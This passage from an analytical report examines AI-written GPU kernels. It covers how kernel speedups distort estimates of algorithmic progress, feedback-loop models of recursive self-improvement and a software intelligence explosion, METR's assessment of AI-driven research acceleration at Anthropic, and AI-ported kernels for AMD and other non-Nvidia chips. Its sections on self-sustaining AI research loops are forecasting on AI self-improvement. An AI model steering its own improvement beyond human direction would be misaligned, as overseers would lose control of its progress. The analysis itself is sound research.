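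Estimates of algorithmic progress can still include kernel gains by accident. When a developer doesn't publish the number of operations in a training run, researchers can estimate it from the number of chips, the running time and a typical utilization. If they assume 40% utilization but better kernels have raised it to 50%, they underestimate the operations by a fifth and credit algorithms with a 1.25x gain that came from kernels.

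Kernels can also affect the estimates through scale. Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run, so any increase in operations makes transformers look better by comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using the same transformer design and only increased compute at the historical rate of 4.1x a year, efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to rise by 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, it would not rise at all. If kernels let a developer perform 25% more operations, the apparent gain over an LSTM would be:

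1.25^(ln 1.63 / ln 4.1) ≈ 1.08

The estimate would therefore show 8% algorithmic progress even though no one had changed the algorithm.

Operation-based estimates also cover little of reinforcement learning, because developers publish few figures on the compute it uses. Faster text generation can save a lot of computing time in reinforcement learning, since generating attempts probably took more than half of the GPU time in Beam's two main training stages. Most current estimates would leave out this gain even if they measured time.

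### Estimates in time

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the least time on eight H100s. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Contestants changed the model's design, training method, number formats and kernels, and a second saved counts the same whichever change produced it.

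*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) separates savings in operations from other sources of speedup, using AI models' estimates of how many operations each record-setting run used. Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations. Everything else, including better kernels, contributed only about 1.1x between 2024 and 2026.

The contest's starting code already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, which left less room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't show that kernels matter little in general. The 1.1x is also a net figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, reports that a single PyTorch upgrade made the training run 9% faster in 2024, which accounts for almost the whole 1.1x. Either contestants found few other gains of this kind, or those gains were offset by design changes that lowered utilization.

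A comparison over a longer period leaves more room for systems gains. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach estimates that hardware had become 10 times cheaper for the same peak speed and that Karpathy needed a third of the operations. That leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for higher utilization and other systems gains. But no one outside OpenAI knows exactly how GPT-2 was trained. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI went through the training data 10 times. If it was 20 times, the remaining factor would be close to 1.

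*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a similar split for nanochat, a newer model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 at one 600th of the cost:

6 (hardware) × 5 (algorithms) × 2.5 (systems software) × 8 (data) = 600

These factors are rough guesses, and they start from the same estimate of GPT-2's cost, so they aren't independent support for Gundlach's result. If they are about right, systems software contributed about 14% a year over seven years.

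*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) uses a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, which excludes kernel gains. A kernel that doubled the speed of every step would not change the score, and a method that needed 2% fewer steps would improve it even if each step took 10% longer.

### Estimates in money

Price-based estimates include kernel gains along with many other factors. Examples are the 13-fold yearly fall in price that Roodman and Bye found and the 3x a year that Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress in *The Price of Progress*. The 3x is close to the 2.8x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for the operations needed to train models, but it measures the cost of running them.

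A price index that follows individual models should come closer to isolating systems gains, because the models stay the same. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that such an index fell by about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52%. Kernels may have improved faster than this index suggests, because a company can keep the savings as profit or pass them on by launching a cheaper new model instead of cutting the price of an old one.

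Some estimates count algorithmic and systems gains together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. His figure included both better model designs and ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware.

The table summarizes what the main estimates measure.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures | Includes kernel gains? |
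|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8x | Operations to train a model | No |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2.1x | Operations to train a model | No |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10x | Operations to train a model | Only by accident |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60x | Operations to train a model | Only by accident |
| Gundlach, from the speedrun | 1.6x | Operations to train a small model | No, listed separately |
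| Amodei | 4x | Mixed | Yes |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | Price of running a model, without hardware and margins | Yes |
| Roodman and Bye | 13x | Price of running a model | Yes |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1x | Price of running a model | Yes |

### Hard cases

Some improvements change more than one factor. Lower precision is an example. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 test, switching to 8-bit numbers doubled the chips' peak speed but made training only 22% faster. There are two correct ways to record this gain:

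| Peak speed used | Change in peak speed | Change in utilization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1x | 1.22x | 1.22x |
| 8-bit | 2x | 0.61x | 1.22x |

Multiplying the 2x from one row by the 1.22x from the other would give 2.44x, twice the real gain. Lower precision can also make training less effective. If the model needed 5% more operations to reach the same performance, the real gain would fall to 1.16x, and an estimate that counted only operations would show a loss.

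Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, reduces the number of operations but needs a suitable kernel to save time. Suppose attention accounts for 30% of a model's operations and running time, and a sparse version skips 80% of those operations without reducing quality. The model then needs 76% as many operations, a 1.32x gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the first sparse kernel runs at half the old utilization, running time falls only to 82% of the original, a 1.22x gain. A later kernel that restores the old utilization can provide the remaining factor of 1.08, which counts as a utilization gain even though it depends on the new algorithm.

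The usual shortcut for estimating training compute, six operations per parameter per token, ignores attention, so an estimate based on it would show no gain from sparse attention.

Developers also choose some model designs because they run fast. In multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, attention heads share stored data. It performed worse than ordinary attention on texts of the same length, but its smaller memory use made long texts practical. On those texts, ordinary attention would have left the arithmetic units almost idle. Operation counts reflect the loss in quality but not the gain in speed. If such a design needed 5% more operations but raised utilization from 40% to 50%, training would still be 1.19 times as fast.

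The transformer is a much larger example. An LSTM has to process a text one token after another, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU far busier. Operation counts leave out this part of the transformer's advantage. They overstate the gain from mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues credit these models with a 2x saving in operations, but if the extra communication lowers utilization from 40% to 30%, training becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

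### One set of gains, several totals

Suppose a laboratory doubles its number of chips, raises utilization from 40% to 50% and finds a method that needs a third fewer operations for the same result. The type of chip, its price and the length of the training run stay the same. The laboratory's effective compute rises by:

2 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 3.75

The 1.5 is 1 ÷ (2/3), because each operation now achieves 1.5 times as much. Each type of measurement would cover a different part of this total.

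| Measurement | Calculation | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power of the chips | 2 | 2x |
| Operations performed in training | 2 × 1.25 | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic progress, counted in operations | 1.5 | 1.5x |
| Speed or cost of reaching the old result on the same chips | 1.25 × 1.5 | 1.875x |
| Effective compute | 2 × 1.25 × 1.5 | 3.75x |

A forecaster can get the right total of 3.75x by multiplying either the operations performed by algorithmic progress measured in operations (2.5 × 1.5) or peak computing power by the gain in speed (2 × 1.875). Multiplying peak computing power by algorithmic progress measured in operations leaves out the kernel gains and gives 3x. Multiplying the operations performed by the gain in speed counts the kernel gains twice and gives 4.7x.

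Both mistakes are easy to make with published figures. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Multiplying this by the 2.8x from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues would omit any change in utilization, while multiplying the 5x yearly growth in frontier training compute by Amodei's 4x would count that change twice.

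Double counting can also happen when kernel work only restores lost utilization. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, because a larger number of chips is harder to connect efficiently. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, a real 1.5x improvement. But if the company doubled its chips, it now performs only twice as many operations as before. Multiplying the doubling in chips by the 1.5x improvement would wrongly give three times as many.

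Measuring chips only by their peak speed can also lead people to credit software with a hardware gain. Jason Li of Epoch AI developed an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6x (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If the chips' output also rose 4.6x, dividing that by the 2.6x growth in peak speed would suggest a 1.8x software gain that actually came from better hardware.

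For kernels, these errors are small compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. A 1.25x gain is minor when the credible interval runs from 2x to 50x a year, and utilization can't keep rising forever. The distinction matters more when forecasting what AI-written kernels will add. Past growth in training operations already includes improvements in utilization, so a forecaster who extends that trend should add only gains beyond those past improvements.

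## Can faster kernels set off self-sustaining acceleration?

Faster kernels almost certainly can't set off self-sustaining acceleration alone. Each gain in computing power would have to produce an equally large gain in the next round, and on current figures it produces roughly a tenth of that. Kernels matter more in a larger loop where AI models do most kinds of AI research, because faster kernels free computing power for experiments, and a shortage of that power may limit progress once research labor is cheap. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but its public findings don't show how much kernels contributed.

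### A loop that fades or grows

Suppose faster kernels raise a developer's computing power by 25%. The next model is slightly better as a result and finds a further gain, which helps the model after that. The feedback gain, *k*, is the share of one round's gain that reappears in the next. Gains multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. If the first gain is *g* = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223, the total is:

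total = g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k), if k is below 1

| Feedback gain *k* | First round | Second round | Third round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25x | 1.02x | 1.002x | 1.28x |
| 0.2 | 1.25x | 1.05x | 1.01x | 1.32x |
| 0.5 | 1.25x | 1.12x | 1.06x | 1.56x |
| 0.8 | 1.25x | 1.20x | 1.15x | 3.05x |
| 1 | 1.25x | 1.25x | 1.25x | Grows until it meets a limit |
| 1.2 | 1.25x | 1.31x | 1.38x | Grows faster until it meets a limit |

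With *k* at 0.5, the first four rounds produce 94% of the total gain. If each round took six months, the loop would turn a 1.25x gain into about 1.5x over two years. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow more than sixfold over the same period.

Even a loop with *k* above 1 would soon reach the hardware ceiling. At Beam's 21% utilization, software could raise throughput by at most 3.8x if 80% utilization is achievable. The gains would reach that ceiling in the sixth round with *k* at 1, and in the fifth with *k* at 1.2. New chips would raise the ceiling, but only as fast as companies can design and build them.

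### How large is the feedback gain?

For kernels alone, *k* is the product of two factors:

k = share of the gain that reaches the next model × kernel gain per unit of model progress

The company controls the first factor. If it uses all the freed chips to serve customers, the factor is zero unless the extra revenue pays for more chips. OpenAI has said it wants to pass its savings on to users, which suggests a value well below 1.

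The second factor depends on how much better models improve kernels, and published figures allow a crude estimate. Frontier training compute grows about 5x a year, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 2.8x, so effective compute grows about 14x. If a year of such progress produced OpenAI's 1.25x gain from kernels, the second factor is:

ln 1.25 / ln 14 ≈ 0.08

So even if the whole saving went into the next model, *k* would be only 0.08, and a 1.25x gain would grow to 1.28x. Including OpenAI's better draft model raises *k* to 0.14 and the total to 1.30x. The estimate would double if OpenAI's gains took six months instead of a year. It also assumes that training kernels improve as much as serving kernels.

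For *k* to reach 1, each 14-fold rise in effective compute would have to make the whole system 14 times as fast. That speedup is several times larger than the hardware allows.

The feedback gain can be higher briefly when models first overtake human experts. On the operations in Li and colleagues' test, a company with expert kernels would gain nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels and 15% from GPT-6 Astra's. Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra only closed the gap with kernels the company already had.

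A developer could measure the second factor directly by giving successive models the same production system, tools and search budget, then comparing the resulting throughput with the models' effective compute. No company has published such a test.

### When AI does the research too

AI models can improve more than kernels. In a software intelligence explosion, they would do all AI research and keep accelerating progress without more chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research organization, set out an influential model of this in 2025.

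In the model, doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, which speeds up progress, but good ideas also become harder to find, which slows it down. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

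| Returns *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

The parameter *r* plays the role of *k* for the whole loop. A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually makes software about *r*% more efficient, enough to run about *r*% more AI researchers. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. With *r* at 2, the formula allows any number of doublings within 41 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration.

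Adding researchers may help less than this suggests, because they duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect and separates two ways better technology helps research. Efficiency gains provide more AI research per unit of compute, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Faster kernels are efficiency gains, because they let the same compute run more copies of a model. They expand what AI can do only by helping to train a better successor. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, and no amount of other work could substitute for it, even infinitely fast AI would make research only five times as fast.

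### Do experiments run out of chips?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a million AI researchers would learn very little without compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labor, data and compute for training runs.

How serious the bottleneck is depends on how well labor can replace experiments. For example, researchers might think harder before running a test, or get more information out of each one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labor *L* and experiment compute *E* start out equally important, a standard formula for research output is:

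output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows the effect of making labor ten times as productive, with and without a 25% increase in experiment compute from faster kernels.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10x labor | With 10x labor and 1.25x compute | Extra output from the kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1x | 1.25x | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.2x | 22% |
| 1 | 3.2x | 3.5x | 12% |
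| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3x | 4.6x | 6% |

Faster kernels are therefore most valuable when compute is the tightest bottleneck. When σ is zero, ten times as much labor adds no output, while the 25% gain from kernels raises output by the full 25%.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimates of σ for frontier AI companies. Its baseline model suggests that labor and compute are strong substitutes, so compute would not prevent an explosion. Its second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and estimates σ at about zero, which suggests the opposite. Both results are tentative because data on research compute and wages were limited. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments or have to test ideas at close to full scale.

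If full-scale tests are necessary, faster kernels might help less than the table suggests. Suppose they give a developer 25% more computing power, and the developer uses it to make both its experiments and its final training run 25% larger. It then runs as many experiments as before. Faster kernels relieve this bottleneck only if the developer runs more experiments instead of larger ones.

Faster kernels can also increase both labor and experiment compute, because AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chips as their experiments. In one common model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so 25% more experiment compute makes research 11% faster. If AI did all the research labor and faster kernels also increased that labor by 25%, research would be 25% faster. A smarter AI model that raised labor by 25% without freeing any chips would make research only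 13% faster.

More compute for experiments raises the pace of progress, whereas a more efficient training run gives a one-time gain by delivering a given model sooner. The faster pace fades as ideas become harder to find, unless computing power keeps growing. The hardware ceiling also limits how much faster research can get. With these exponents, a developer that used the entire 3.8x speedup available at Beam's utilization for experiments would do research about 1.8 times as fast.

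### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free model use for the work.

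METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Analysis | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |

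*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The benchmarks also cover mostly tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them.

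METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or a 1.7x speedup. Applying the same share to the 1.4x estimate gives about 1.3x. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A precedent is the earlier acceleration Epoch AI found, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

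Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust its judgment.

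The public findings also contain no figures for individual stages of model development, so they don't isolate the effect of kernels. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR measured training compute in operations, its count would include any extra training that faster kernels made possible, so its finding limits how much kernels could have helped through larger training runs. Kernels could still have helped by freeing chips for experiments or for running AI agents.

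A rough calculation suggests that the direct contribution of faster kernels was small. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about 4x a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If its training compute grew equally fast and algorithms improved 2.8x a year, effective compute would normally grow about 11x. If benchmark progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, progress 1.9 times as fast would require about 9x more effective compute over the year, on top of the usual 11x. A 1.25x gain from kernels would supply about a tenth of that on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic has not said whether its kernels improved by that much.

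### What the acceleration implies about bottlenecks

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so it is hard to tell how far it applies to experiment compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers what the assessment implies for each:

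| Stage | Davidson's view after the assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labor | Much stronger than expected |
| More labor increases total research effort | Stronger than expected, but compute may still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces better models | Slightly stronger than expected |

Davidson argues that the doubling of progress rules out the strongest form of the compute objection. If σ were close to zero, a surge in labor would have achieved little, because compute growth had not sped up. The bottleneck could still appear later, as labor becomes more abundant. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so developers would need more training compute to discover them. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way", and expects full automation to make AI progress two to three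 times as fast even without one.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes that compute stayed on its earlier trend. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, even if its training runs don't grow any faster. If labor and experiment compute both rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the effect, given the exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from 80% to 44%.

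This weakens Davidson's inference, because if the acceleration needed more experiment compute, it doesn't show that labor alone is enough. But Tadepalli's result depends on Anthropic having moved that many chips into research, which the public evidence doesn't establish. Chips are scarce, and giving more of them to researchers leaves fewer for customers.

AI-written kernels make it harder to divide credit between AI and compute. If they supplied part of the extra experiment compute, AI caused that part too, but Tadepalli's method would count it as compute even though no one bought more chips to get it.

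### How much faster do researchers work?

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Since training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast.
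2. Algorithms come from labor and experiment compute. If both matter equally and compute follows its old path, labor must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. The necessary increase may now be about 10x.

A 10x increase here means every researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, since they would get in each other's way. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calls the figure very uncertain. The figure is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report.

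More experiment compute would reduce the labor needed. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and compute stays on its old path, Cotra's second step implies that 6.25x more labor is needed. If kernels provided 25% more experiment compute, 5x more labor would be enough.

An estimate from July 2026 started from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff write. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't speed up the other half of their work. With σ at 1, their total output rises by:

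8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x for values of σ from 0.5 to 2, so it barely depends on how easily coding and other work substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast to produce so much code. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup produces the same amount.

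AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code, which lowers the range to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. With the 0.55 exponent, a 2.5x gain makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take 3.5 times as much labor.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work if AI writes longer programs to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also ask AI for tools and extra analyses they wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of the remainder had little value, the eightfold rise would shrink to 2.7x, and the increase in researchers' output to 1.6x. Some of the code may also be for Anthropic's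 products and contribute nothing to research.

Kwa thinks the true figure is probably still above 2x, because AI helps with more than coding. Kwa's estimate is also several months older than Cotra's, and Anthropic's models improved in between, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Both depend heavily on the assumed balance between labor and compute.

Staff surveys don't settle the question. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated, at the median, that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that the company define precisely what it is measuring, and says an outside group should ideally run the survey. Developers can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR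 experiment, they thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing. METR also pointed out that AI could accelerate research substantially before it can do all of the work, so evidence that models can't replace researchers doesn't rule out a large speedup.

### When people become the bottleneck

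When one part of research speeds up, the other parts limit overall progress more, as Amdahl's law implies for kernels. Anthropic reports that this has already happened to its engineers. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and human review of that code has become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

Automated review can relieve some of the pressure. Claude now checks every proposed change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website.

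Kernels need less human review than most code because a test program can do much of the checking. But faster kernels could lengthen the review queue, because they free chips to run more agents, which write more code.

Choosing what to try next may be harder to automate than review. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore useful for catching mistakes, but these results don't show that they could direct the research themselves.

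If models learn to direct research, Anthropic expects progress to depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. Kernel work would then matter more than it does today, because models could put the saved chip time into further research without waiting for people.

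## Do AI-written kernels weaken the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA software?

AI-written kernels weaken part of Nvidia's software advantage because they make it much quicker to get a model running on another company's chips. They help less with communication between chips and with testing, which require a lot of hardware. In the strongest case so far, Anthropic said in November 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview got one of Anthropic's models processing prompts on AMD's MI355X GPU in about three days, instead of the usual 6 to 12 months. That work didn't include text generation or training, and reports of it include no comparison with Nvidia's chips.

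A wider choice of chips matters to the feedback loop because it can give a developer more computing power for the same money, or computing power it couldn't otherwise buy.

### What ties users to Nvidia

Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA. PyTorch and nearly every other major AI framework run on it directly, so a model works on Nvidia's GPUs without changes. Developers often have to rewrite much of the underlying code to use other chips (Wheatley, 2026, *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup*). The table lists the main parts of Nvidia's advantage, some under names taken from Introl's *NVIDIA's Unassailable Position*, with an assessment of how far a kernel-writing model could replace each one.

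| Part of the advantage | Examples | Can a kernel-writing model replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned libraries | cuDNN for neural networks, cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic | Mostly |
| Engineers who know the chips | Nvidia's own staff and its customers' kernel teams | Partly |
| Existing code | Millions of lines of company software | Partly: it can translate the code, but someone has to test the result |
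| Communication between chips | NCCL | Partly: testing takes many connected chips |
| Debugging and profiling tools | Nsight, CUDA-GDB | No: the model needs these tools itself |
| Years of testing by other users | Frameworks that developers test first on Nvidia GPUs | No |

The libraries are the easiest part of CUDA to replace. With the Ave system, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote kernels for AMD's MI300X that ran at 89 to 99% of the speed of the best ones written by experts.

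Agents can also do some of the work of scarce engineers. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis gets newly released models running on AMD and Nvidia chips for its benchmark. An agent finds the published settings, starts the test and reads any error messages. It then fixes the serving software itself or asks a person for help. The team has the equivalent of two and a half engineers and says it couldn't have worked this fast three to six months earlier.

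Communication software is harder to replace, because an agent can test a kernel on one GPU but needs a cluster to test how dozens of GPUs exchange data. AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia gives its own software developers, according to Shan and colleagues. Agents make this shortage worse, because an engineer who used to need a couple of servers for such work can now run dozens of agents at once, each of which needs GPUs to test its code.

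Some of this software is becoming available to rivals without help from AI. In June 2026, Nvidia accepted AMD's changes to NIXL, a library that moves stored attention data between GPUs. AMD had previously maintained a separate copy.

### Anthropic's work on AMD's chips

Anthropic has described its work on AMD's MI355X chip twice. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports one of these accounts, which Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, gave at an AMD conference in July 2026. An engineer connected a rack of the chips to Claude, told it to get the rack running and left for the weekend. Brown said the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept rising over the weekend. Anthropic had declined AMD's offer of engineering help.

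The second account comes from Anthropic's presentation to investors before its stock market listing. The fullest report of it is *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技.

| | July account | November account |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | A weekend | About three days |
| Model | Anthropic's "leading model" | One internal model |
| Work covered | Running the model | Processing prompts |
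| Kernels that Claude wrote or ported | Not given | Nearly 100% |
| People's part | One engineer started the work | Little intervention |
| Performance | Rose throughout the weekend | Good enough to use |
| Speed compared with Nvidia chips | Not given | Not given |

The times match, so these are probably two accounts of the same work. 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配* described a complete port in July, but a footnote in the November presentation limits the claim to prompt processing for a single model.

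This limit is substantial because a chip that generates text also needs attention kernels that handle one new token at a time, and software that manages the stored data of many users. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass. But a chip that only processes prompts can still be useful, because a serving system can generate text on separate chips, which can come from a different company. AMD and the chipmaker Cerebras, for example, plan to combine their hardware in this way.

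"Good enough to use" could mean many things. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, for example, the MI355X's roughly 100-fold gain on DeepSeek V4 started from a version that used ordinary PyTorch code for the attention step and didn't yet support the model's 4-bit weights on this chip. Claude clearly did some tuning, since performance rose over the weekend, but without a comparison it is unclear how much was left to do.

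The baseline of 6 to 12 months also makes the speedup look larger, because it is Anthropic's figure for the traditional method, which takes dozens of engineers. Sharpe, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* that the software company Modular tuned its system for the same family of chips in 14 days. Modular had already spent several years building a platform that makes it easier to move to new chips. Three days is 60 to 120 times faster than Anthropic's baseline but only about five times faster than Modular, and the two companies didn't do the same job. Anthropic may have had a similar head start, since it already ran Claude on more than one kind of chip.

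AMD confirmed in July that Anthropic was using the MI355X and announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of the newer MI450 series. The companies also plan to use Claude to improve ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. AMD didn't mention the weekend port or give any performance figures in its announcement.

Claude may have to repeat much of the work for AMD's new chips. The MI455X, which Anthropic ordered, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, according to Shan and colleagues. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is much closer to its current generation. AMD's customers therefore have more kernels to rewrite, which makes automatic kernel writing more valuable to AMD than to Nvidia.

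### How AMD compares with Nvidia on open models

Public benchmarks provide some of the comparison missing from Anthropic's accounts, but for other models. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that the MI355X was still 4.7 to 5.3 times slower than Nvidia's GB200 rack in March 2026, even after its 7.7x gain on Kimi K2.5.

Better kernels could close only part of that gap, because the GB200 rack links 72 GPUs and an MI355X server links only eight. AMD's new Helios rack also links 72 GPUs, but in July 2026 its software couldn't yet spread a model's experts across many GPUs.

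AMD does better in comparisons between small groups of chips. On MiniMax M3, released later in 2026, the MI355X caught up with Nvidia's B200, according to Shan and colleagues. In *Efficient MiniMax-M3 Inference on AMD Instinct GPUs*, AMD says it took the lead within days of the model's launch and that Nvidia then "caught up fast". Engineers at both companies did this work, and it is unclear how much of it agents did.

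### A chip with almost no software

The startup Infinity reports an even faster result on a non-GPU chip. Its founder, Jeremy Nixon, told Business Insider that agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chipmaker d-Matrix in about ten hours, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. He called this proof that rivals can overcome one of Nvidia's main advantages.

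The reported work is narrower than a new CUDA. Infinity says its agent reached 92% of peak performance on d-Matrix's chip ten hours after first using the hardware, and had three leading models running from start to finish within ten days (The Next Web, *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI*). The 92% probably refers to matrix multiplication, because d-Matrix's *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* says Infinity had that working across the chip's 32 compute units within hours, and complete models within days.

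CUDA also includes debuggers, profilers and libraries for many kinds of programs, and thousands of companies have tested it. Ten hours of work on one chip can't reproduce that. The agent wrote, tested and revised the kernels, but people set the direction of the work.

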